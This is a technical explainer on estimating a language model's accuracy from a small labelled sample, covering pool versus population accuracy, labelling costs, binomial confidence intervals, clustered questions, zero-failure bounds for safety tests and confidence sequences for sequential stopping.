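# Estimating a language model's accuracy from a small labelled sample: error bounds and stopping rules

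## What is being estimated, and what a label costs

An evaluator can estimate how often a language model gets its tasks right by checking a sample of its answers, then state how far the estimate may be from the truth. Checking only a sample saves money, because a person or a program has to judge each answer. When that takes a doctor or a lawyer, checking the answers can cost far more than producing them. Most of the methods come from survey sampling, which estimates a share of a population from some of its members, and from sequential analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with when to stop collecting data.

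### Pool accuracy and population accuracy

The evaluator starts with a pool, a fixed set of $N$ test items: exam questions, say, or patients' messages, or faults in a piece of software. The model produces an output for an item, and a label settles whether that output is right. A label can come from a reference answer, an expert's verdict or a set of automatic tests. Write $z_j = 1$ if the model is right on item $j$ and $z_j = 0$ if it is wrong. Pool accuracy is then the share of ones,

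$$\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} z_j ,$$

and labelling the whole pool would reveal it exactly. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, define their target this way and treat every $z_j$ as a fixed number that the evaluator has not seen yet. The only chance involved is in which items the evaluator picks.

One such 0 or 1 can take a lot of work to produce. For a medical triage benchmark in *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three physicians read each case and took the majority vote as the correct answer. Experts also disagree. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) asked pairs of physicians to judge independently whether a model's replies to Japanese health consultations met each of 911 criteria, and the two agreed on 75.6% of them. The usual error bounds treat each label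 as correct, so such disagreement adds uncertainty that the interval doesn't include.

Population accuracy is the model's expected accuracy on the wider source of questions from which the pool came, $\mu = \mathbb{E}[z]$, where $z$ is the result on a new question from that source. *New Report* (February 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, calls pool accuracy "benchmark accuracy" and population accuracy "generalized accuracy". *CELEUS* (2026), which describes a procedure for choosing items and updating an interval as labels come in, uses the corresponding error rates, pool risk and population risk.

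Suppose a homework-help service has collected 10,000 questions from its users. It labels 300 of them, picked at random, and finds the model right on 240, or 80%. If it labelled the other 9,700, it might find 7,910 right in all, and it would then know that the pool accuracy is exactly 79.1%. But the service presumably cares about next month's questions too, and the 10,000 are only a sample of what users ask. Another batch of 10,000 would have given a slightly different share. The standard deviation of that share, roughly its typical distance from the long-run value, is about 0.4 percentage points, and labelling more of the pool would not remove this variation.

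With only 300 labels, the 80% estimate is typically off by about 2.3 points, whether the target is accuracy on the pool or on the population. The difference between the two targets starts to matter when the evaluator labels a large part of the pool, which happens soonest with small pools. *CELEUS* accounts for it by widening the interval by a fixed allowance at each end. At the default settings, the allowance is 1.5 points for a pool of 10,000 and 10.5 points for a pool of 200, so even an evaluator who labels all 200 items cannot estimate population accuracy to within 5 points by this method.

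The right target depends on what the result is for. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) recommends the fixed benchmark as the target for reporting a score on a published test, comparing two models on the same problems or auditing an item bank, because a repeat of the evaluation would use the same problems. When the problems represent a whole kind of task, the target is the wider population of such problems, which NIST says is often what evaluators want to estimate.

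Population accuracy is also harder to defend as a target, because its arithmetic assumes that the pool is a random draw from its source, and many benchmarks are not. Wu and colleagues avoid this assumption because curated test suites often include adversarial and edge cases. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) used the 100 most recent public problems from the programming site LeetCode, and they call it an idealisation to treat these problems as a sample from a larger population.

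Their experiment illustrates how much the choice of target changes an interval. They ran 16 models on 99 of those problems, five times each under two prompts. Treating a model's 495 runs under one prompt as independent produced an interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for the fixed 99. A model's runs on one problem mostly agree. On about 80% of problems, all five passed or all five failed, so 495 runs provide little more information about new problems than 99 would. For the fixed 99, differences in difficulty between problems add no error because every problem is in the test, and only the variation between runs of the same problem counts. Once the intervals allowed for the choice of problems, the data could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours on the leaderboard.

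### From 300 labels to an interval

An estimator is a rule that turns the labelled results into a guess at the accuracy. The plainest one is the average over the set $S$ of the $n$ labelled items,

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in S} z_i ,$$

which gives 240/300 in the example. A different draw of 300 questions would have given a somewhat different figure. What makes an estimator good or bad is how all these possible figures lie around the truth.

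Bias is the distance between their mean and the truth:

$$\text{bias} = \mathbb{E}[\hat\theta] - \theta .$$

If the graders preferred short questions, and the model did better on those, the average would be too high, and grading more short questions would not correct the error. Picking items uniformly at random makes the bias zero, as Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Select, Label, Evaluate*, though the estimate can still vary widely from draw to draw. The estimate is then unbiased for pool accuracy whatever the pool contains, but it is unbiased for population accuracy only if the pool is itself a fair draw from the population.

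Variance measures the spread from draw to draw, as the average squared distance of the possible figures from their own mean:

$$\text{variance} = \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat\theta - \mathbb{E}[\hat\theta])^2\big].$$

The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, which is 2.3 points in the example. A method with a lower variance reaches the same precision with fewer labels, so much of the research in this field tries to lower the variance without introducing bias.

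A confidence interval puts a margin around the estimate,

$$[\hat\theta - h,\ \hat\theta + h],$$

where $h$ is the half-width. (Some methods give intervals with unequal sides.) For 240 right out of 300, the textbook 95% interval has a half-width of about 4.5 points and runs from 75.5% to 84.5%. Coverage is how often intervals made by the same procedure contain the true value:

$$\text{coverage} = \Pr\big(\hat\theta - h \le \theta \le \hat\theta + h\big).$$

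A 95% interval should have coverage of at least 0.95. Coverage describes the procedure that produces the intervals. Pool accuracy is fixed and either lies between 75.5% and 84.5% or doesn't, but the sample, and therefore the interval, changes with each repetition.

Coverage guarantees also differ in strength. Wu and colleagues prove theirs in the limit of many labels, so at any real labelling budget the coverage is approximately 95%. A finite-sample bound holds for the actual number of labels, but the interval is usually wider.

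### Four kinds of evaluation cost

Papers use "evaluation cost" to mean at least four different things, and a method that reduces one may leave the others unchanged or increase them.

The price of a human label depends on who gives it. Purificato and colleagues use a vendor's price of two cents for a simple text label. Licensed physicians received $4 for each instance they assessed for *ProMedical* (2026), a project on medical language models. If answers are open-ended, someone may first have to write a rubric, the list of criteria for scoring one case. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians spent an average of 17.7 minutes on each accepted rubric, or about $29.50 at $100 an hour, while a language model wrote rubrics for about two cents each.

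Calls to the tested model are the main expense when the model works as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps by running commands and reading the results. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, uses automatic tests to decide whether a repair works, so the label is nearly free once the run is over. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives June 2026 figures of $715 to $935 for one pass with three frontier models, or roughly $1.40 to $1.90 a task. A pass through the related SWE-bench Multimodal cost up to $2,270.

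Running the same item repeatedly multiplies that second expense, and how much it reduces the error depends on the target. For accuracy on new problems, Zhou and colleagues found that even unlimited repetition would narrow the median model's interval by at most 14%. On their benchmark, repetition is worthwhile only when an extra problem costs more than about 3.5 runs. For accuracy on a fixed set, once the model has run on every problem, only repetition can reduce the error further.

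Calls to an automatic judge, a second model that grades the first, are cheap. *FutureSim* (2026), which replays world events to test forecasting agents, puts the cost of more than 10,000 such calls at under $50. The judge's verdict is the label if "right" means that the judge accepts the answer. If "right" means that an expert would accept it, the verdict is only a surrogate score, a guess at the label. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) takes this second view. It collects expert ratings for only some of the items and uses judge ratings as auxiliary data.

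The main families of methods save different things. Whatever saves calls to the tested model saves their repeats as well.

| Method | Human labels | Calls to the tested model | Calls to a judge or surrogate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, of fixed size or with early stopping | saves | saves | none |
| Dividing the pool into groups | saves | saves, unless the grouping uses the model's outputs | none, unless the grouping uses them |
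| Choosing items by the model's own outputs | saves | no saving: whole pool first | sometimes one per item |
| Automatic judge plus a few human labels | saves | no saving on the items the judge sees | at least one per item |
| Choosing items by earlier models' records | saves | saves | none |
| Predicting an agent's outcome during the run | no saving | shortens each run | none |

The last of these is the method of Shi and colleagues, which stops a run once a trained classifier predicts the result with high confidence. It cut 13% to 26% of agents' steps, and 89% to 97% of its predictions were correct. The score includes the wrong predictions as if they were actual results.

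Methods that use the model's outputs to choose what to label can cost more than they save. Purificato and colleagues first run the model on the whole test set, as do the uncertainty-guided versions of *CELEUS*, whose appendix gives a formula for the break-even price. Take the pool of 10,000 again, and suppose that such a method needs 150 labels where random sampling needs 300. It saves 150 labels but requires 9,700 extra model calls. At one cent a call, these cost $97, so the method is cheaper overall if a label costs more than about 65 cents. At $1.50 a call, a typical price for the software tasks above, they cost $14,550, and a label would have to cost more than $97. If the outputs already exist, for example in the logs of a service that has been answering users for months, the extra calls cost nothing.

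Cheap labels are of little use if the resulting interval estimates the wrong accuracy, or covers the right one less often than it should. The ordinary 95% coverage is calculated for a number of labels fixed in advance. An evaluator who recomputes the interval after every label, and stops as soon as it is narrow enough, may get lower coverage than that. So for every method, it matters whether the interval is for the pool's accuracy or the population's, and whether the guarantee still holds when the evaluator stops.

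## Error bounds for a random sample of fixed size

In the simplest plan, the evaluator fixes the number of labels $n$ in advance, draws $n$ items uniformly at random, labels them all and computes one interval at the end. The evaluator can choose from several types of interval, which can differ a good deal. In the earlier example of 240 right answers out of 300, the widest of the five intervals below is more than twice as wide as the narrowest.

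Suppose for now that each draw is independent of the others, which is nearly true when the pool is much larger than the sample. The number of right answers then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in $n$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $\theta$. The same formulas apply to population accuracy, with $\mu$ in place of $\theta$, if the pool is a random sample from its source.

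### Five intervals from the same 300 labels

A single label is 1 with probability $\theta$ and 0 otherwise, so its variance is $\theta(1-\theta)$, and the average of $n$ independent labels has variance $\theta(1-\theta)/n$. By the central limit theorem, the distribution of this average approaches the bell-shaped normal distribution as $n$ grows. A normal variable lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time, so in about 95% of samples

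$$|\hat\theta - \theta| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{n}} .$$

The unknown $\theta$ is on both sides. The textbook interval, which statisticians call the Wald interval, simply puts the estimate in its place under the root:

$$\hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)}{n}} .$$

This substitution works badly near 0% and 100%. If a model gets all of 20 questions right, the half-width is zero, which wrongly implies that 20 questions are enough to know the model's accuracy exactly. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows intervals that shrink to zero width, and others that extend past 100%, on a real 20-question benchmark of tool use.

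The Wilson interval keeps $\theta$ under the root and solves the inequality for it. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval. With $z = 1.96$ they are

$$\frac{\hat\theta + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm \frac{z}{2n}\sqrt{4n\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)+z^2}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}} .$$

The interval's centre moves slightly towards 50%, and its width stays sensible when the observed accuracy is near 0% or 100%. For example, 20 correct answers out of 20 give an interval of 83.9% to 100%. The interval is still approximate because it is based on the normal distribution.

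Clopper and Pearson used the binomial distribution itself. Take $k$ right answers out of $n$. The lower end $\theta_L$ is the accuracy at which a count of $k$ or more would have a probability of only 2.5%, and the upper end $\theta_U$ is the accuracy at which a count of $k$ or fewer would:

$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}\theta_L^{\,i}(1-\theta_L)^{n-i} = 0.025, \qquad \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\theta_U^{\,i}(1-\theta_U)^{n-i} = 0.025 .$$

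If $k=0$, the lower end is 0, and if $k=n$, the upper end is 1. The coverage is at least 95% for every $n$ and every accuracy. It is usually somewhat higher because the count can only be a whole number.

Hoeffding's bound does without the binomial distribution. It requires independent results with the same mean that lie between 0 and 1, so it also covers partial credit, such as the share of a rubric's criteria that an answer meets. The proof works with the exponential of the error. For any such result $Z$ and any $\lambda>0$, $\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda(Z-\theta)}] \le e^{\lambda^2/8}$. Multiply this over the $n$ results, then use Markov's inequality, by which a positive quantity exceeds a level $a$ with probability at most its mean divided by $a$. This gives

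$$\Pr(\hat\theta-\theta \ge h) \le e^{-n\lambda h + n\lambda^2/8} ,$$

and $\lambda = 4h$ makes the right side as small as possible, $e^{-2nh^2}$. Errors in the other direction obey the same bound. Allowing 2.5% for each direction and solving for $h$ gives

$$h = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}} \approx \frac{1.36}{\sqrt n} .$$

The accuracy has dropped out of this half-width, because the proof allows for the worst case. That is wasteful when the model is nearly always right and its results vary little. An older result, Bennett's inequality, gives a narrower bound for low variance, but the evaluator would have to know the true variance. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, proved a version that uses the variance in the sample, $V_n$, which for right-or-wrong labels is $\frac{n}{n-1}\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)$. Their bound is for errors in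 one direction. With 2.5% for each direction, the half-width is

$$h = \sqrt{\frac{2V_n\ln 80}{n}} + \frac{7\ln 80}{3(n-1)} .$$

The bound needs the extra last term because the variance is unknown. This term shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, faster than the square-root term, but it is large in small samples.

| Interval | 240 right out of 300 | 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 75.5% to 84.5% | approximate |
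| Wilson | 75.1% to 84.1% | approximate |
| Clopper–Pearson | 75.0% to 84.4% | proved for every $n$ |
| Hoeffding | 72.2% to 87.8% | proved for every $n$ |
| Empirical Bernstein | 69.7% to 90.3% | proved for every $n \ge 2$ |

Clopper–Pearson has a proved guarantee and is barely wider than Wald here, so for right-or-wrong labels there is little reason to report a Hoeffding interval instead. The Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein bounds are useful for partial credit, where Clopper–Pearson doesn't apply, and as components of other methods.

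### How many labels a given precision takes

To plan an evaluation, the evaluator fixes the half-width $h$ and solves for $n$. The normal formula gives $n = 1.96^2\,\theta(1-\theta)/h^2$, and Hoeffding's bound gives $n = \ln(40)/(2h^2)$. For 95% intervals, these are the numbers:

| Half-width | Normal, 50% accuracy | Normal, 90% accuracy | Hoeffding, any accuracy | Empirical Bernstein, 50% | Empirical Bernstein, 90% |
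|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 385 | 139 | 738 | 1,253 | 663 |
| ±2 points | 2,401 | 865 | 4,612 | 6,461 | 2,906 |
| ±1 point | 9,604 | 3,458 | 18,445 | 23,913 | 9,828 |

The half-width enters as a square because independent errors partly cancel. The variance of an average falls in proportion to $1/n$, and its standard deviation, which sets the width of the interval, only in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. Halving the error therefore takes four times the labels, and going from ±5 points to ±1 takes 25 times as many. (For empirical Bernstein the factor is a little smaller, thanks to the faster-shrinking term.)

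The error bound depends on the model's accuracy because accuracy determines the variance of one label, which is 0.25 at 50% accuracy and 0.09 at 90%. When the pool contains few wrong answers, random samples can't differ much from one another. An evaluator who doesn't know the accuracy can plan for 50%, the worst case, and will usually get a narrower interval than planned. Dividing the pool into groups of similar difficulty also narrows the interval, because results vary less within a group.

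Hoeffding's bound needs about twice as many labels as the normal formula at 50% accuracy and more than five times as many at 90%. Given enough labels, empirical Bernstein gives a tighter bound than Hoeffding's when accuracy is above about 70% or below about 30%. For a model that is right 99% of the time, empirical Bernstein needs about 2,500 labels to reach ±1 point, while Hoeffding needs 18,445. For right-or-wrong labels, Clopper–Pearson needs far fewer than either. In the worst case, it needs roughly 400 labels for ±5 points and 9,700 for ±1 point.

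### Sampling without replacement

Evaluators rarely pay to label the same item twice. They draw without replacement, and once the sample is a sizeable part of the pool, the formulas above overstate the error for pool accuracy. Labelled items contribute no error, and only the remaining $N-n$ are in doubt. The variance of the average becomes

$$\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{n}\cdot\frac{N-n}{N-1},$$

so the normal half-width shrinks by the factor $\sqrt{(N-n)/(N-1)}$, which reaches zero when the whole pool has labels. If the uncorrected formula asks for $n_0$ labels, the corrected number is

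$$n = \frac{n_0}{1+(n_0-1)/N} .$$

For a pool of 3,000 items and a worst-case target of ±2 points, the uncorrected sample size is 2,401 labels, or 80% of the pool. The correction divides this by $1 + 2{,}400/3{,}000 = 1.8$, which reduces it to about 1,334. For the homework-help service's 300 labels out of 10,000, the correction only reduces the half-width from 4.53 points to 4.46.

The correction narrows only the interval for pool accuracy. The same 1,334 labels estimate population accuracy to within 2.7 points, and labelling all 3,000 would still leave a margin of error of ±1.8 points.

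The normal interval is still approximate with this correction. Hoeffding's bound applies unchanged to draws without replacement. Clopper and Pearson's argument also applies if the hypergeometric distribution, which describes such draws exactly, replaces the binomial.

### How often normal intervals miss

The approximation behind the Wald interval improves as $n$ grows, and many textbooks allow it once the expected numbers of right and wrong answers both reach 5 or 10. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, checked this by computing the coverage directly from the binomial distribution. At 50% accuracy, a nominal 95% interval has coverage of 95.1% with 17 labels but only 91.9% with 40. The 40 labels satisfy the textbook rule, since 20 right and 20 wrong answers are expected. With 100 labels, coverage is 95.2% if the true failure rate is 10.6% and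 91.1% if it is 10.7%.

Their most extreme example is a failure rate of 0.5%. Coverage climbs slowly to 94.5% at 591 labels, then drops to 79.2% at 592. The drop comes from samples with exactly one failure, which occur about 15% of the time. The interval from such a sample extends just past 0.5% at 591 labels but ends just below it at 592, so the intervals from all those samples now miss the true rate. Since an evaluator doesn't know the true failure rate beforehand, they can't avoid these drops by choosing a lucky $n$.

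Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, or the very similar Bayesian Jeffreys interval, for samples of up to 40. For larger samples they prefer the simpler Agresti–Coull interval, which at the 95% level amounts to adding two right and two wrong answers to the data and then applying the Wald formula. In *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2002) found that the Wilson interval, despite its better coverage, is on average shorter than Wald's, except when the accuracy is near 0% or 100%.

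Bowyer and colleagues ran a similar check for language model evaluations. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100% and simulated 200 evaluations for each accuracy at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They repeated this with five random seeds. At 100 questions, the 95% normal intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, so they missed it 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. Coverage was worse for smaller evaluations and for the bootstrap, which estimates the error by resampling the observed results.

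Wilson intervals had close to 95% coverage at every sample size, as did a Bayesian interval whose prior treats all accuracies as equally likely. The simulation somewhat favoured the Bayesian interval, because the researchers drew the true accuracies from that same prior. When they drew them from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals tended to be too wide in small samples, which is safer than being too narrow.

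The sample size at which normal (Wald) intervals become safe depends on the accuracy. For 240 correct answers out of 300, the endpoints of the Wald and Wilson intervals differ by less than half a percentage point. But Wilson takes one line of code, so an evaluator gains nothing by choosing Wald even in this case.

### Questions that come in groups

These bounds assume independent results, but many benchmarks contain sets of related questions. A reading test may have 15 questions about one passage, and a model that misinterprets the passage will get many of them wrong.

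Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, written at the AI company Anthropic, proposed that developers publish a standard error with every score, meaning the estimated standard deviation of the estimate, and that they adjust it for such groups. Miller treats the questions as a random draw from an infinite supply of possible questions, so the target is population accuracy. For independent questions the standard error is the familiar $\text{SE} = \sqrt{\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)/n}$. For groups, or clusters, it becomes

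$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}(z_{i,c}-\hat\theta)(z_{j,c}-\hat\theta)}\; ,$$

where $z_{i,c}$ is the result on question $i$ of cluster $c$. The added products are positive when two questions in the same cluster are both right or both wrong, and negative when they differ. If results within clusters are unrelated, the products cancel out and the ordinary standard error returns.

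On results from Anthropic's models, the adjustment raised the standard error from 0.46 to 0.51 points on RACE-H, a reading test with about three questions per passage. The increase was from 0.86 to 1.62 on MGSM, which poses each of 250 maths problems in ten languages, and from 0.44 to 1.34 on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages. DROP's standard error roughly tripled, so its variance rose about ninefold. Its effective sample size, the number of independent questions that would give the same precision, is therefore only a little over 1,000.

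The adjustment applies when estimating population accuracy or sampling whole clusters. An evaluator who draws individual items uniformly at random from a pool, and wants only the accuracy on that pool, can ignore the clusters because an item's chance of selection doesn't depend on its cluster.

Miller also recommends comparing two models on the same questions and computing the standard error from the per-question differences. Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, and this shared variation cancels when the scores are subtracted. Even so, in Miller's worked example with fictional but realistic values, detecting a three-point difference 80% of the time takes about 969 independent questions.

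Later work mostly accepts the case for error bars and disputes how to compute them. *evalci* (2026) presents a Python library for Miller's formulas, on the grounds that the statistics already existed and only a standard implementation was missing. In *Cer-Eval*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) object that such error bars have no valid guarantee at finite sample sizes, and derive how many labels an evaluation with repeated checking needs. In the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, clustered standard errors also gave too little coverage with little data, and only a Bayesian model that included the clusters reached the stated level.

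*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) reports the most thorough test on real results. Qiu ran a small maths model on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns each of its school maths templates into many variants, and repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems. The score had a standard deviation of 2.65 points when the 100 problems came from different templates, and 9.24 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. Ordinary intervals stayed about as wide as before, so their coverage fell from 99% to 51%. Resampling whole templates from the evaluated set, the bootstrap counterpart of clustered standard errors, raised coverage to only 85%. On 40 software tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the same approach had 53% coverage with tasks from two code repositories and 0% with tasks from one, because a single repository contains no information about how much repositories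 differ.

Qiu's remedy is to take that information from earlier results. Survey statisticians use the design effect, the factor by which clusters of $m$ items multiply the variance:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho .$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between results from the same cluster. Results on 15 other questions gave $\rho = 0.74$ for GSM-Symbolic, so using ten variants per template multiplies the variance by $1 + 9\times 0.74 = 7.66$, and 100 problems give about as much information as 13 independent ones. Multiplying the width of the ordinary intervals by the square root of 7.66, which is 2.77, restored coverage to 93–98% on the designs that concentrated problems in few templates. This correction did not work for pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, where coverage with ten templates was 76%.

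Qiu also had to correct for finite pools to predict how much the error grows when an evaluator uses fewer sources. SWE-bench Verified has only 12 repositories, so a sample can easily include most of them. With the correction, the predictions were usually within 3%, except when all 40 tasks came from one repository. Without it, they were off by 13% to 21% on GSM-Symbolic and 25% to 35% on SWE-bench.

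Deciding what counts as a cluster takes judgement. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examines whether the data can separate neighbours among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. Treating questions as independent leaves 4 of the 9 neighbouring pairs unresolved, treating the 14 subjects as clusters leaves 6, and treating four levels of difficulty as clusters leaves all 9. But almost any grouping that explains differences in results will produce a large design effect. Qiu demonstrated this on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, where groups of the same subject and level looked like strong clusters, but the excess error disappeared once every draw had the same mix of subjects and levels. If a new edition of MMLU-Pro would keep the same 14 subjects in the same proportions, the subjects are not a random draw, and the count of 4 is probably more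 accurate.

### When no failure turns up

Evaluators sometimes want to show that a model almost never does something, such as recommending a dangerous dose or complying with a harmful request. The sample may then contain no failures, in which case the Wald interval has zero width and doesn't give the useful upper limit on the failure rate that the evaluator needs.

The Clopper–Pearson argument still works. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent labels is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

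$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n} ,$$

because $-\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It puts the whole 5% on one side, and the two-sided interval would end at about $3.7/n$. With no failures in 300 labels, the evaluator can say that the failure rate is below about 1%.

Lowering the bound to 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 labels with no failures. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which deals with object detection by laser scanners, derives the same minimum for any test that is valid for every distribution of results and never treats fewer failures as weaker evidence. The other proved bounds need many more labels with no failures, about 8,600 for one-sided empirical Bernstein and about 1.5 million for Hoeffding.

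If the sample contains one failure, the number of labels required rises to roughly 4,740, so a good model can miss the target with 2,995 labels. A model that fails in only one of every 10,000 cases, a tenth of the allowed rate, has a 26% chance of at least one failure in a sample of that size.

Most safety tests are smaller than this. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reviewed eight public test suites, the largest with 2,100 items. A model that fails at a rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 59% chance of showing no failures on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, and a 12% chance on the largest suite. The correct report for no failures in 520 requests is an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate, or about 1 in 174. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 100 takes only 299 labels with no failures, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many items.

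An evaluator needs fewer labels when the pool is fixed. Suppose the pool has 3,000 items and the evaluator wants to rule out three or more failures, again a rate of 1 in 1,000. If there were three, a random sample of 1,895 items would miss all of them less than 5% of the time, so 1,895 labels with no failures are enough for this pool, but they don't give the same assurance about the next 3,000 items.

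The rule of three also requires independent results. Test prompts often come from a small number of templates, and a model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the others, so a sample with no failures is more likely than the formula implies. Repeated answers to the same prompt cause the same problem. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses on 4 of 328 prompts. The exact interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card doesn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. A reader therefore can't work out how often a single response was harmful, which is the rate a user would experience.

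## Intervals that stay valid when checked after every label

Labels often arrive one at a time, and an evaluator may recompute a fixed-sample interval after each one and stop once the result looks clear. This makes the final interval more likely to miss the true accuracy, because each recomputation is another chance for a miss, and the evaluator is more likely to stop when one occurs.

### How the misses add up

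Suppose a model is right on exactly half of a very large pool, and an evaluator wants to know whether its accuracy is above or below 50%. The evaluator computes the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval after every label and stops as soon as the interval excludes 50%.

This can first happen at the sixth label. Six right answers in a row give an interval that starts at 54.1%, and six wrong ones give its mirror image. The chance of one or the other is 2 in 64, or 3.1%. The next opportunity is the ninth label, where eight right or eight wrong answers are enough. Counting the sequences of answers that reach such a point gives the exact error rates:

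| Labels so far | Chance that the interval at this label misses 50% | Chance that at least one interval so far has missed it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 9 | 3.9% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 4.1% | 10.7% |
| 50 | 3.3% | 17.1% |

Clopper and Pearson proved that each interval on its own has at least 95% coverage. But if a model's true accuracy is 50%, and evaluators check the interval after every label and stop once it excludes 50%, 17.1% of them will wrongly report a difference from 50% within 50 labels.

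The chance that at least one interval misses the true accuracy keeps growing towards 100% as labels are added. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the error $|\hat\theta_t-\theta|$ after $t$ labels keeps returning to about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln\ln t/t}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of one label. This eventually exceeds $1.96\,\sigma/\sqrt t$, or any other fixed multiple of $\sigma/\sqrt t$, so an evaluator who keeps adding labels and checking will always find an ordinary interval that misses.

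Klim McPherson showed in 1974 that checking a clinical trial's accumulating data ten times without adjustment raises a 5% error rate to nearly 20%, as the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis* recounts. In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) object for the same reason to using intervals designed for a fixed sample size when the evaluator pays for each question and wants to stop once the estimate is accurate enough. The Wald interval is especially bad for this purpose because its width is zero after one label, so an evaluator who checked from the start would stop immediately.

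### Dividing the error probability among planned looks

The simplest remedy is to decide beforehand when to look and to divide the 5% among the looks. The chance that at least one interval misses is at most the sum of the separate chances. With ten looks, one after every 100 labels, each interval may miss 0.5% of the time. Hoeffding's half-width at 1,000 labels then grows from 4.3 points to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.005)}{2\times 1000}} \approx 0.055 ,$$

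or 5.5 points. This is somewhat wasteful because the looks share most of their data, so their misses tend to coincide. McPherson calculated that in the same scenario of ten looks, each could use a threshold of 1.07% and the overall error rate would still be 5%. Group sequential designs for clinical trials build on such calculations.

An evaluator who wants to check the interval after every label, with no upper limit on the number of labels, can allow an error probability of $0.05/(t(t+1))$ at label $t$. These probabilities add up to 5% over infinitely many labels. At 1,000 labels, the Hoeffding half-width becomes 9.4 points, more than twice what it would be if the sample size were fixed in advance. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) compares this kind of splitting with a method designed for continuous checking, on data with occasional extreme values.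 Showing that a mean was above zero took 880 observations with splitting and 246 with the other method.

### A Hoeffding bound that holds at every label

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals $C_1, C_2, \dots$ that all contain the true value at once with the stated probability:

$$\Pr(\theta \in C_t \text{ for every } t) \ge 0.95 .$$

If the intervals all contain the truth, then so does the one at which the evaluator stops, whatever the reason for stopping.

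Hoeffding's bound extends to this setting with one change to its proof. The proof for a fixed sample applies Markov's inequality to the product of the terms $e^{\lambda(Z_i-\theta)}$. To follow the product from label to label, divide each term by the bound on its mean, $e^{\lambda^2/8}$:

$$L_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t} e^{\lambda(Z_i-\theta)-\lambda^2/8}, \qquad L_0 = 1 .$$

Each new label multiplies $L_t$ by a positive factor whose mean is at most 1. Probabilists call such a process a nonnegative supermartingale, or a martingale if the mean is exactly 1. Jean Ville proved in 1939 what now replaces Markov's inequality. If a process of this kind starts at 1, then for any level $a > 1$

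$$\Pr(L_t \ge a \text{ for some } t) \le \frac{1}{a} .$$

To see why, suppose a gambler starts with $1 in a game that is fair or worse, and plans to quit on reaching $20. If the gambler reached $20 more than 5% of the time, they would leave with more than $1 on average, which such a game doesn't allow.

Taking $a = 40$ for errors in each direction and solving for the error gives, at every $t$ at once,

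$$|\hat\theta_t-\theta| < \frac{\ln 40}{\lambda t}+\frac{\lambda}{8} .$$

The evaluator has to choose $\lambda$ in advance. Setting it to 0.172 makes the bound as tight as possible at 1,000 labels, where the half-width is 4.3 points, exactly the same as for a fixed sample. At other sample sizes, the interval is wider than the fixed-sample one. Its half-width is 23.6 points at 100 labels, against 13.6 for a fixed sample, and 2.4 points at 10,000, against 1.4. The half-width can never fall below $\lambda/8$, about 2.1 points.

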